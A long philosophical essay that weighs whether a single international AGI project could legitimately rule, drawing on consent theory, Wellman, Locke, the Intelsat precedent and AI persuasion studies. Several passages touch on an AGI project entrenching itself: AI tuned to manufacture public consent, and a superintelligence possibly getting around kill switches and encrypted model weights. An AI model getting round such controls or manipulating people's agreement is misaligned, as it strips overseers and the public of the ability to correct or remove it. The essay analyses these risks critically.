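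In Estlund's main example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant is organising help for the injured. She tells a passenger called Joe that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses, although he could easily help. According to consent theory, his refusal means she has no authority over him. In Estlund's words, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe is under her authority anyway.

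Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, lays out the reasoning in nine steps, which come down to five:

1. If a person's refusal is void, she is in the position, as far as authority goes, that she would be in if she had consented.
2. If she had consented, she would be under the authority.
3. A refusal to accept authority is void if it is wrong.
4. So a person who wrongly refuses an authority is under it anyway.
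5. A person whom nobody asked is also under it, if it would have been wrong for her to refuse.

The last step matters because hardly anyone gets the chance to accept or refuse a government. Estlund argues that people who were never asked have missed only a trivial choice if they would have been bound whichever answer they gave.

### The argument for an AGI project

A defender of a single project could use this theory as follows.

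1. Unless one project controls the development of AGI, a catastrophe is likely.
2. This project can prevent the catastrophe if people follow its directions.
3. So it would be wrong to refuse to accept its authority.
4. A wrongful refusal to accept authority is void.
5. So the project has authority over everyone, including people who refuse and people it never asked.

This argument avoids the earlier difficulties that millions of people would vote no and that babies can't vote. It also handles the particularity problem better than the veil of ignorance does, since Joe has to obey the attendant who is actually there, rather than just anyone with good training.

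### If other arrangements would work

Suppose two flight attendants survive the crash, and each offers to lead a rescue party. Joe would be wrong to help neither. But if he turns one down to join the other, he has done nothing wrong, and the one he turned down has no authority over him.

Arrangements other than a single project might also prevent a catastrophe. Governments might ban dangerous training everywhere and inspect one another's data centres, or several projects might work under common limits. If one of these arrangements would be about as safe as a single project, a country could reject the single project and support the alternative without doing wrong.

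Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, thinks that any duty to consent has a similar problem. Either it leaves you a choice, in which case you may refuse a particular arrangement, or it is so specific that you already have the duty your consent was supposed to create. He imagines neighbours who have each agreed to lend the others one garden tool a month. When a neighbour asks, you must agree to lend something, but you may choose what. If you had already promised him the hedge trimmer at ten on Saturday, you would have no choice, but he would not need your consent again either.

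The first half of this dilemma is less damaging when no alternative remains. If only one attendant survives, Joe can't hold out for another. Likewise, if every other country had joined a project and the danger was close, a single government could hardly insist on starting again with a different plan. This holds only if the project did not remove the alternatives itself. An attendant who had locked her colleague away could not tell Joe that she was the only one available, and a project that had wrecked the talks on an inspection treaty could not appeal to the lack of one.

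### If experts disagree

Everyone at the crash can see the injured, but the danger from AGI is much less visible, and informed people disagree about whether a single project would reduce it.

Suppose there are two doctors on the plane. One wants to carry the injured out at once because the fuel may catch fire, while the other thinks that moving them will kill some. If Joe sides with the second doctor and refuses to help move them, and she turns out to be wrong, he has made a mistake, but he isn't despicable. A refusal is void only if it is wrongful, and an honest mistake about evidence that divides the experts usually isn't wrongful.

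The defender can reply that people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely might still be wrong to refuse, just as a 10 per cent chance of fire is reason enough to evacuate a building. This is a good reply to someone who objects only to the expense, but a poor one to someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that a faction will capture the project and keep control of it permanently, because caution then counts against the project as well.

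Even if the project's experts are right, it doesn't follow that they should be in charge. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He requires a justification of political power to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious objections don't count under this requirement, but some mistaken ones do. For instance, even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing atheists.

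By that standard, an AGI project would have to establish both the danger and its own ability to deal with it in terms that reasonable sceptics could accept. A clear warning might be enough, for example if an AI took over a power grid and independent laboratories then examined the AI. But if the project's only evidence was a warning from its own AI, whose reasoning nobody else could follow, sceptics would be in much the same position as the atheists.

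### Whose refusal would be wrong, and what they would be refusing

Joe's refusal is wrong partly because the attendant needs his help. A company about to start a dangerous training run is in a similar position, because the outcome may depend on its cooperation. But the danger is the same whether or not a farmer in Bolivia accepts the project, so this reason doesn't apply to him.

Citizens of ordinary states are often like the farmer, but Estlund argues that they would still be wrong to refuse to promise to obey the law. One tax evader makes little difference, but tax evasion in the United States cost about $353 billion in 2001, according to an official estimate. He thinks many people break laws because they believe they are justified, and that they could hardly believe this if they had promised to obey. Refusing would therefore be wrong because each person's promise would help to reduce the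 total loss.

He makes this argument for democracies that tend to decide well, and it transfers badly to an AGI project. A tax system needs the cooperation of nearly everyone who earns money, but most people could refuse to promise the project anything without weakening a ban on dangerous training.

Whether refusal is wrong also depends on how much the project asks for. Joe would be wrong to refuse the attendant's orders while people are bleeding, but he could properly refuse to obey the attendant for the rest of his life. Similarly, a government might be wrong to refuse to suspend a training run for a month but right to refuse permanent rule by the project's board. The third premise is therefore most plausible when the project asks for very little.

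### Whether people have a right to refuse wrongly

Many rights protect bad choices. Estlund accepts that sex is always impermissible if someone refuses it, however bad their reasons. He also imagines that you ask to borrow his car to go to the cinema, when he isn't using it and you have recently lent him yours several times. He would be wrong to refuse, but if he did, you still wouldn't be allowed to take the car.

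Other wrongful refusals do seem to lose their force. If your flatmate never lets you play the stereo, his objections eventually stop counting. Estlund admits he doesn't know exactly what separates these refusals from the ones that keep their force. He suggests it may matter whether ignoring the refusal would let somebody interfere with a person's body or property. Ignoring a refusal of authority would put a person under a duty to obey, but it wouldn't allow anyone to do anything to him.

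He relies on this distinction again in his reply to Edmundson (2011), who argues that theories of this kind lack too many of consent's virtues to justify political obligation. In one of Edmundson's cases, a rich man wrongly refuses to give a five-dollar bill to a destitute man who needs it for food. If wrongful refusals can be void, it seems we should treat the money as a gift. Estlund answers that this would permit the poor man to do things to the rich man, such as taking the bill out of his hand, whereas "normative consent permits nothing".

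This reply helps the theory but makes it much less useful to an AGI project. Suppose a laboratory wrongly refuses to stop a training run. At most, the theory gives the laboratory's staff a duty to stop when the project tells them to. It doesn't allow the project to enter the building, confiscate the chips or arrest anyone, so the project would need a different argument for using force.

The distinction is also open to doubt, because a duty to obey can burden a person far more than lending a car does. Suppose a hospital is short of staff during an epidemic, and a retired surgeon refuses to return to work because she prefers golf. She may be acting wrongly, but few people would conclude that the hospital's manager can now assign her to the night shift and that she must turn up. If people can wrongly refuse an employer's authority and still be free of it, the same may be true of a project's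 authority.

### Whether a void refusal is a consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a void refusal doesn't count as consent. When a man agrees to do something deeply immoral, his agreement leaves his earlier duties unchanged. A void refusal should also change nothing, so Joe would have whatever duties he had before the attendant spoke to him. Perhaps the only difference is that she may keep asking him, whereas people normally have to accept a no.

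Estlund's definition instead gives a void refusal the effect of valid consent, because void consent has the effect of a valid refusal. Otherwise, he thinks, each might refer back to the other without end. But a person can also have given no answer, as Joe had not before the attendant asked him. Treating his void refusal as no answer would stop the regress without putting him under her authority. An AGI project that relied on void refusals might likewise gain only the right to ask again.

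### Whether Joe must obey or only help

The theory's best support is the strong impression that Joe has to do what the attendant tells him. But his duty may only be to help the injured, which he can best do by following someone who knows what to do.

Estlund answers this with an example in which the leader makes a small mistake. The attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages from an overhead locker, but Joe rightly thinks it would be wiser to find fresh water first. Unless a great deal depends on it, he should still fetch the bandages because she is in charge. This requires a duty to obey that holds despite her minor errors, since a duty merely to follow good leadership would end whenever she was wrong.

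Estlund contrasts the attendant with another of Edmundson's characters, an ageing actor called "Foghorn" Wilson, whose booming voice lets him direct people after a crash. Passengers should follow Wilson because everyone can hear him, but only until he points them the wrong way, so in Estlund's view he has no authority. A project that told every data centre when to shut down might be more like Wilson than the attendant. Its orders would matter because everyone had to act at the same moment, and a government that could see an order was mistaken might have no duty to follow it.

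Frank thinks even the attendant's case can be explained without a duty to consent. If following her is the best way to deal with the emergency, Joe already has a duty to obey her, and a promise would only confirm it. Or he may only have a duty to keep out of her way. Estlund replies that the reasons that make it wrong to refuse authority need not be enough to create that authority by themselves. For example, if a driver asks a passenger to follow his requests about looking after the car, it may be wrong of her to refuse even though he has no authority over her yet. Estlund leaves it to his critics to show that wherever refusing would be wrong, authority would exist anyway.

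That is a fair reply to the claim that his theory is redundant, but it doesn't show that such authority exists. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* argues that a state never gains authority by being the best or only body able to do something important. An AGI project would face the same objection, because its claim to authority rests entirely on being the only body able to prevent the catastrophe.

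### Wellman's rescue without consent

A defender could give up on consent and argue directly from the duty to rescue people. Wellman, in *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, asks why taxation isn't like slavery, since a state also takes part of what people earn without their agreement. He answers that states are justified because three things are true:

1. They provide vitally important benefits.
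2. People could not get these benefits without states.
3. States can provide them without imposing unreasonable costs on the people they coerce.

He thinks only danger to others can justify coercing a person. The benefit to her is not enough, just as an investment company may not take over your savings just because it would manage them better. In his best-known example, Amy has a seizure and will die unless Beth gets her to hospital, and the only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is away. Beth may take the car without asking. But she may not take it if a taxi is waiting, and she may not cut off Cathy's arm even if that were the only way to save Amy.

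Unlike normative consent, this account includes a permission to use force. If a laboratory were about to release an AI that might kill millions of people, the project would be permitted to stop the release by force, and the laboratory's loss of money would be a reasonable cost.

The second condition is harder for an AGI project to meet than for a state. Wellman compares states with a world without government, where even well-meaning people would fight because nobody could make common rules, enforce them or settle disputes impartially. An AGI project would arise in a world that already has about two hundred states, many with courts, police and inspectors. Its defenders have to show that these governments could not manage the danger together, which is much harder than showing that life without government would be terrible.

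The third condition limits what the project may do. Closing a data centre for a month costs its owner money, which the project could pay back. Permanent rule by an unelected board would take away everyone's chance to change their government, which looks more like the case of Cathy's arm than the case of her car. If the only alternative really were extinction, even that loss might be reasonable, but the project would have to show that no smaller sacrifice would work.

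Beth's permission to take the car also gives her no right to give Cathy orders. Wellman does defend a duty to obey the law, but he has to add a principle of fairness, because one person's disobedience would not bring back the chaos of life without a state. On this principle, everyone should do a fair share of the rescue, which in a state means obeying its laws. For an AGI project, most people's fair share might only be to refrain from building dangerous AI, which they wouldn't have built anyway.

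### Orders that end with the emergency

Suppose a training run at a laboratory in one country will produce an uncontrollable AI within days, the evidence convinces even the sceptics, and only the project knows how to shut the run down safely. If normative consent works, the laboratory's engineers must follow the project's instructions, even if they would have carried out two of the steps in a different order. If they refuse, then on Wellman's account the project may force its way in, and perhaps also close nearby data centres for a few days to keep the AI from spreading.

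As with the doctor and the unconscious patient, these powers would end when the emergency does. Once the paramedics reach the crash, the flight attendant can't tell Joe to carry her luggage, and Cathy gets her car back when Amy is safely in hospital.

A fire officer may order you out of a burning house, and you would be wrong to stay and argue, but this doesn't give her authority to govern the town. A defender of the project's authority might reply that the AI emergency would never end, because somebody could always try again. Towns also face a permanent risk of fire, so they have time to set up a fire brigade by law, limit its powers and replace its chief. Countries could do the same for dangerous AI.

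Estlund doubts that even actual consent can justify lasting power, because people change their minds. He sees no good reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to terms he accepted as a student. It would be odder still to hold someone for decades to terms he rejected, on the grounds that it was once wrong of him to refuse them in an emergency.

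## Consent given after the project has taken power

An emergency might permit a project to act, but not to keep ruling afterwards. The project's defenders could accept this and propose a temporary mandate, under which the project would first deal with the danger and then ask people to agree to a permanent arrangement.

Seeking wider consent after the project has taken power has advantages. A few governments can agree on interim terms much faster than the whole world can agree on permanent ones. People asked later could judge the project by its record, the kind of judgement Greene's "quality consent" requires. They would also be choosing without a catastrophe days away.

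### What a later yes could do

If a hiker leads a lost group without asking and the others agree to it that evening, their agreement might give her the right to lead from then on. It might also retroactively justify what she did that afternoon, when she ordered a man with a bad ankle over a ridge. She might also have claimed at the outset that she already had the right to lead because the others would agree by evening.

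Later consent can plausibly authorise rule from then on. Naturalised citizens consent to a government that existed before they arrived, and few people would call their oath void for that reason.

It is harder to see how later consent could authorise the takeover itself. The law sometimes allows retroactive consent when someone has acted in your name. If your cousin buys a boat for you without permission and you decide to keep it, the law generally treats the purchase as if you had authorised it from the start. But if he takes a boat you already own and you later let him keep it, you have forgiven him or given him a present, and he still took it without permission. A project that disarmed a country against its will would be like the cousin who took your boat. The country's people might forgive the project, but each of them could forgive only what it had done to her, and nobody could forgive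 it on behalf of people who died in the takeover.

The claim that expected consent authorises rule now would be the most useful to a project, because it would cover the period before people consent. It has a respectable model in *Paternalism* (1972), where the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. Parents make this wager because a small child can't yet decide for herself, but most of the people a project would govern can. They might also never consent, in which case the project would never have had the right it had been using for years. Expecting consent doesn't give the project a right to rule before it is given, just as expecting to inherit your aunt's house doesn't entitle you to move in while she is alive.

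A further problem arises if the project can influence whether people later consent. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a psychological process that would convert each of two people to the other's religion against their will. Both would then hold their new beliefs sincerely, yet Rawls thinks nobody may put them through it. Similarly, a project that could change people's minds could predict their consent with great confidence, but that prediction would not justify taking power.

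### Founding a government and joining one

Rawls's lectures on Locke, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish originating consent, which sets up a political authority, from joining consent, which people give to an authority that already exists. The encyclopedia reads joining consent as including people's continuing judgement of how the authority performs. Locke thought that people born under a government consent to it one at a time, as each comes of age, so hardly anybody notices. Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, finds a second line of thought in Locke, in which consent is an ongoing part of a political relationship rather than a single act that precedes it.

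Consent given after an AGI project took power would be consent to join an existing authority. Locke also describes people joining an existing society, but its founders had put only themselves under its authority and left everyone else as they were. A project that took power over everyone would not have begun this way, since its founders' agreement could cover only the founders.

Locke discusses people in roughly this position in section 192 of the *Second Treatise*, where he argues that the Greek Christians could justly throw off Turkish rule whenever they were strong enough, although their ancestors had lived under it for generations. He thinks a people can freely consent to such a government only once they are at full liberty to choose their rulers, or at least have standing laws that they or their representatives freely accepted. A conqueror would therefore have to allow one of these before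 its subjects could consent.

### The interim clause in MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty, which gives the United States a majority of the votes in a project with nine founding members, is meant to be temporary. The text Forethought published requires the members to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have two years. If it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to settle the permanent terms before any member had the power AGI would bring. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, and therefore when the five years began.

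The clause is one of the better features of the plan, and it fits MacAskill's wish to avoid locking in major decisions. But it has large gaps. It doesn't specify who would negotiate the definitive arrangements, what majority could approve them, or what would happen if the deadline were missed. If the members treated the new terms as an amendment to the treaty, they would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any terms it disliked.

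### How Intelsat's members renegotiated

The clause follows the precedent of Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat began under interim agreements that strongly favoured the United States, and how its members later replaced them.

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent at first. The agreements also guaranteed that the US share would never fall below half. The United States still needed some allied votes for the most important decisions, such as the type of satellite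 and the budget.

The other governments accepted these terms because they were promised new ones. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to report by 1 January 1969 on what should come next, and to represent "all shades of opinion" in its report. The United States then had three months to call a conference. The members hoped to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the committee could also recommend making the interim terms permanent. The interim terms would continue until new ones took effect, however long that took, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had collapsed.

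The Intelsat talks took 27 months. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who took over the American delegation after its first year, recalls that an earlier chairman had expected to finish in one meeting. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and most of the newcomers wanted an international organisation rather than an American one. Japan and Australia put together the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970.

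The United States had begun to make concessions before the conference met. Its proposal, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), would have limited any member to half of the votes, and the final agreement went further.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | US proposal (1967) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60% at first, never below half | At most 50% | At most 40% |
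| Manager | COMSAT | One manager with a similar role | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Meeting of all members | No regular assembly | Yearly, with limited powers | An assembly with one vote per country |
| Separate systems | No regional systems | Domestic satellites | Regional systems, after consultation |

The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that they needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States held about half of the shares, so the other members could not have imposed the terms on it.

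The United States agreed partly because it had already received what it wanted in return, a quick start and control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite. Its negotiators had expected in 1964 that the permanent terms would be less favourable. The American government had also chosen an international system largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and keeping control would have undermined that aim. COMSAT had the most to lose, but Washburn thought its managers recognised that change was inevitable as more countries joined.

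### Whether a project would have to do the same

The United States may have given way because the other members could have left or built rival systems. The interim agreement let any government withdraw on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. Rival systems were a weaker threat. In 1964 European governments considered threatening to build one but realised that they lacked the technology. France and Germany still used an American rocket when they launched a regional satellite called Symphonie in 1974.

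The members' strongest bargaining advantage was probably that the United States needed their cooperation to connect international calls. It could put satellites above every continent, but it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let American companies build them. If Brazil refused, even very good American satellites were of little use for calling Brazil. The United States also needed other countries' agreement on radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote.

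An AGI project would need other countries most at the beginning. TSMC and ASML have roles in the chip supply chain that nobody else can yet fill, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could bargain hard before the project started. They would lose much of this power once the project owned enough chips or could make its own. Intelsat's smaller members expected their position to improve with time and were right to put off the difficult questions, but countries that did the same with an AGI project would face those questions when their bargaining position was weakest.

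Forethought recognises part of this problem. The United States gave up later influence over Intelsat in exchange for early influence, and it may be less willing to make a similar trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

A dominant project might still keep its word. The United States could have dragged out the Intelsat talks but didn't, partly because it cared what other countries thought of it. But it was giving up votes in a telephone business, not control over superintelligence. It also had to behave well to earn other countries' good opinion, while a project with sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to win that opinion without behaving well.

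### Acceptance that the project produces

In an essay in Goodin and Pettit's anthology *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Bernard Williams explains why such approval might be worthless. He starts from the idea that governments exist to replace a situation in which some people terrorise others. A state that claims authority therefore owes each of its subjects a justification, and its success in dominating them is not enough alone. He contrasts such a state with ancient Sparta, whose officials at one time renewed a declaration of war on the Helots, the people Sparta had enslaved. The Spartans claimed no authority over the Helots and openly treated them as enemies. A project that told people they would be wrong to resist would be claiming more than Sparta did, so it would owe them a justification.

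Williams's critical theory principle says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if they accept it only because the power it is supposed to justify has made them do so. He thinks the principle clearly applies when people at the bottom of a racial or sexual hierarchy believe in it, because those at the top have had every opportunity to teach them that belief.

Williams admits that it is difficult to decide when power has "produced" a belief. Suppose the project cures a woman's cancer and she comes to trust it. Its power is part of the explanation, but her trust seems reasonable. In his later book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. The woman already knows why she trusts the project, and she has no reason to stop. Now suppose her neighbour trusts it because its AI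 tested four hundred versions of a conversation on people like him and used the one that worked best. He might well stop trusting it if he found out.

Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is in tension with Williams's wider theory, which tries to draw its standards from political life itself. That is a problem for the theory more than for the principle. A follower of Locke can accept the principle for a simpler reason, because agreement manufactured by a ruler expresses the ruler's will rather than the subject's.

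Dependence on the project's benefits can also undermine consent, even when nobody is deceived. A pensioner may vote for whichever party promises her the most, and her vote still counts, partly because she will have a pension whoever wins. But if the project provided her pension and medical care and might stop both after a no vote, she could vote yes out of fear even if she understood her situation perfectly.

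### What experiments show about AI persuasion

AI systems can already change people's minds in a single conversation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in about 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's view were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents.

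Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran much larger experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference, which fits badly with the result for GPT-4. The most persuasive system moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

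Neither experiment tested whether an AI could persuade people to accept a ruler. The participants had volunteered, and they could hear other opinions as soon as they finished. A change on an attitude scale is also not the same as a changed vote. But a referendum heading for defeat by 55 to 45 would pass if slightly more than one voter in twenty switched from no to yes. A project could talk to every voter for years, with far better systems than these, and it might control most of what voters heard from anyone else.

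The models in the larger study persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and there is nothing wrong with changing your mind because of evidence. It would be a mistake to dismiss all consent from people who had talked to the project's AI, but they would need some way to check whether its evidence was true.

### When a later yes would count

Chile's military government, which seized power in 1973, asked the public more than once to approve its rule. In 1980 it held a vote on a new constitution, with no electoral register and with political parties banned, and announced that 67 per cent had voted yes. The constitution provided for another vote in 1988, on whether General Augusto Pinochet should have eight more years as president. This time there was a register, and the opposition had fifteen minutes of television every night for almost a month and organised its own count.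 Fifty-six per cent voted no, and Pinochet left the presidency in 1990.

The 1988 vote was far from perfect, but people could refuse, and their refusal took effect. They also knew that a no would lead to an open election, because the constitution required one. An AGI project would need to offer a similar choice. If the only alternative on the ballot were an unregulated race to build superintelligence, most people would vote yes whatever they thought of the project. The ballot could instead offer a ban on dangerous training, verified by inspections and binding on the project too, with pensions and hospitals guaranteed whatever the result.

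Voters would also need information that the project didn't control. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people facing a super-persuader might need AI advisers of their own. If the project had a monopoly on AGI, those advisers would be weaker than its systems, but outsiders could at least keep copies of older models that they had examined before the project took power. MacAskill's draft proposes that the AI's constitution forbid loyalty to any one country or person. The constitution should also forbid loyalty to the project, or the AI might campaign for its makers without breaking any rule.

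Above all, the project would have to give way if it lost. Pinochet did so partly because people who still had some power of their own held him to the result. On the night of the vote, the head of the air force told reporters that the no side had won, and by several accounts he refused to approve emergency powers for Pinochet.

In MacAskill's plan, the founding governments would have this role. They could make the project obey a vote by using their kill switches and their shares of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two-thirds of the governments agreed. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible, and a superintelligence might find a way around both safeguards. The governments would have to test the safeguards before AGI is built, while they could still repair a failure.

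The treaty could also specify what happens if the deadline passes. Intelsat's interim terms continued, which suited the strongest member. An AGI treaty could instead require the project to stop training new models until the members agreed on permanent terms, while the ban on everyone else's dangerous training stayed in force. The United States would then have a reason to settle. Smaller members would be able to refuse the terms and hold out for a better deal, though some would probably ask for too much.

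## Whether the same objections defeat every government

Hardly any government has ever met the conditions that an AGI project would have to meet to gain everyone's consent. Denmark has never asked each Dane to accept its rule, and a Dane who objects still has to pay Danish taxes. A defender of the project can use this as an argument against requiring consent at all:

1. If a ruler needs the consent of each subject, no existing state has a right to rule.
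2. Some existing states, such as Denmark, do have a right to rule.
3. So a ruler doesn't need the consent of each subject.
4. So an AGI project's lack of such consent doesn't show that it has no right to rule.

A contributor to a *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013) made a similar complaint about the philosopher Michael Huemer, who denies that any state has authority. The contributor argued that a standard is too demanding if it makes states illegitimate merely because human beings create and run them, and that it isn't very interesting to learn that states fail it.

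The argument is good, but it doesn't show that an AGI project has a right to rule, because the project may lack whatever gives Denmark its right. People also put up with imperfect states partly because they have built their lives around them and because overthrowing a state often kills people, whereas nobody yet depends on a single AGI project. Similarly, a council that tightens its rules on staircases doesn't usually make people pull down old houses with steep stairs, but a builder can't cite those houses to get permission for a new one.

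### States worth having that have no right to be obeyed

Simmons rejects the second premise. Like other philosophical anarchists, he thinks existing states have no right to be obeyed, but he doesn't conclude that people should abolish them.

Philosophical anarchists disagree about why states lack this right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff holds that each person has a duty to judge for herself what is right, and that she neglects this duty if she does something merely because the state told her to. Simmons holds that people have a right not to have others impose duties on them. They can give up this right, so on his view consent could make a state legitimate.

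Simmons, quoted in De Anza College's *Philosophical anarchism*, says there are good reasons not to oppose or disrupt at least some illegitimate states. People should also do much of what a decent state's laws require, because it is right anyway. A Dane who robs his neighbour does wrong whether or not Denmark has authority, but he probably wrongs nobody if he crosses an empty road against a red light.

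*Against Philosophical Anarchism* argues that this position either is incoherent or amounts to one of its rivals, ordinary support for the state or the kind of anarchism that would abolish it. The worry is that if Denmark may justifiably enforce its laws, it seems to have all the authority it needs, and if it may not, perhaps it should stop. But the red light case suggests a position in between. The police might be justified in fining everyone who crosses on red, because they can't judge each case, even though this man had no duty to wait.

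On Simmons's view, neither Denmark nor an AGI project has a right to rule, but Denmark may still be worth having even if the project is not. Simmons agrees with Locke that life without any state, though dangerous, is better than life under a cruel tyrant whom nobody can challenge. A faction that captured a project with a decisive strategic advantage could become such a tyrant. A philosophical anarchist could therefore support Denmark and oppose the project.

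### Authority that comes from benefits

Hume dropped consent altogether. He argued that people should keep their promises because society could not survive if they didn't. He thought they should obey governments for the same reason, so nothing was gained by basing obedience on a promise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that a contract could not create the state, because binding contracts require a state, and he judged laws by whether they made citizens happier.

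Providing benefits doesn't usually entitle anyone to obedience, as Simmons's comparison with a business showed. Later instrumentalists, who base authority on its results, reply that people aren't free to take or leave a state's law as they would a business's service. Raz points out that justice leaves many questions open, such as how long a patent should last or how close to a boundary you may build. Once the law has settled such a question, a person who follows her own equally reasonable rule treats her neighbours unjustly, because they are relying on the law. She can't make up for ignoring Danish property law by giving money to the courts in Kenya.

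An AGI project could make a similar case. After superintelligence, somebody might have to settle who owns an asteroid, or whether a digital mind that copies itself a million times gets a million votes. One set of rules might well be better than several. But states can settle such questions together, as they did in the 1967 treaty that barred countries from claiming the Moon. The project would have to show that a treaty would not work, and even then its argument would cover only the questions that need a common answer.

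Some instrumentalists would accept an undemocratic project. The philosophers Richard Arneson and Steven Wall judge political institutions by how closely they bring about an ideally equal distribution, and they would accept unequal votes if these helped achieve it. A small board that shared the wealth from AGI evenly could do well by this standard. Critics reply that political equality is itself one of the most important kinds of equality.

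The encyclopedia also credits the political theorist Ross Mittiga and the philosopher Fabienne Peter with asking whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate in an extreme situation, where the threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to respond. AGI may meet the first condition. It doesn't yet meet the second, because experts disagree about whether a single project would make the world safer. The third is hard to assess because no government has put a treaty on a single project to its parliament. Even if all three conditions held, they would be a much better argument for emergency decisions than for a permanent ruler.

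### Authority that comes from equality

Christiano and other democrats think results can't settle the matter, because people disagree about which results are just but still have to live under the same laws. If you ignore a vote because you lost it, you claim more say than everyone else. The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to making yourself a dictator.

But someone who thinks a new tax is unjust may ask why equality in voting should matter more than equality in taxation. Christiano answers that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. If they disagree about whether the tax is fair, they can still see equal treatment in the equal vote each of them had. The same principle limits what a majority may do. A majority that takes away a minority's freedom of conscience openly treats the minority's members as inferiors, so the decision has no authority.

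Estlund objects that tossing a coin would also be fair. Christiano's principle helps answer this objection, because a coin toss gives everyone's opinion equal weight only by ignoring them all, which does little to show people respect.

This theory explains how Denmark could have authority over Danes who never consented, and why an AGI project might not have it over Bolivians. Bolivians would have no vote on a company's board, and they would have very little say under MacAskill's draft treaty even if Bolivia joined. A defender could correctly reply that many existing states are dictatorships and fail the same test, but this only makes the project comparable to a dictatorship.

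The project might get its authority from democracies without being one. The encyclopedia suggests that different parts of a state may have authority for different reasons. Citizens may owe obedience to a legislature because it combines their equal votes, while courts and officials may get much of their authority from doing their jobs well. Nobody elects nuclear power station inspectors, but a parliament can change their powers or abolish their agency. An AGI project could be such an agency if the parliaments that created it could take its powers back. It would still have no democratic authority over people whose countries had not taken part.

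### How a project compares with a state

Neither theory treats all rulers alike, so it matters how much an AGI project would resemble a state.

People can leave most states, though Hume's comparison with a ship showed that some find it very hard. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when the values built into an AI coerce its users. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you, any more than a vegan supermarket does, as long as you can easily switch to another assistant or go to the butcher yourself. But if that assistant becomes the only practical way to shop, the people who chose its values are coercing you.

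A project that covered nine countries would therefore differ from a large state only in degree, while a worldwide one would differ in kind. Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too uniform. The project could license independent companies to offer models with different values, and let regions opt out of everything except the ban on dangerous training. People could then choose which assistant to use, but they still couldn't choose who set the limits that applied everywhere.

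States also have rivals. Suppose there are 200 governments with equal populations, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny at any time. On average, 20 will be tyrannies, and a tenth of humanity will live under them. If a single government with the same 10 per cent chance rules everyone, the average is still a tenth. But when there are 200 governments, the 180 or so that aren't tyrannies can take in refugees, broadcast the news and put pressure on the tyrants. Under a single government, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under a tyranny, with no other government to do these things.

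This difference is a matter of degree until the project gains a decisive strategic advantage and other governments can no longer stop it together, when it becomes a difference in kind. The project could reduce the difference by leaving the chip factories under other governments' control, or by letting outsiders run models only slightly weaker than its own, though those outsiders might build something dangerous.

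An AGI project would differ most from existing governments in how hard it would be to remove its rulers. Voters can dismiss a democratic government, and even dictators depend on people who may stop obeying. Hume wrote in another essay that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have only opinion to support them. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. An AGI project with automated soldiers and officials would need nobody's cooperation. Dictators also die, but the aims built into the project's AI could outlive every member of its board.

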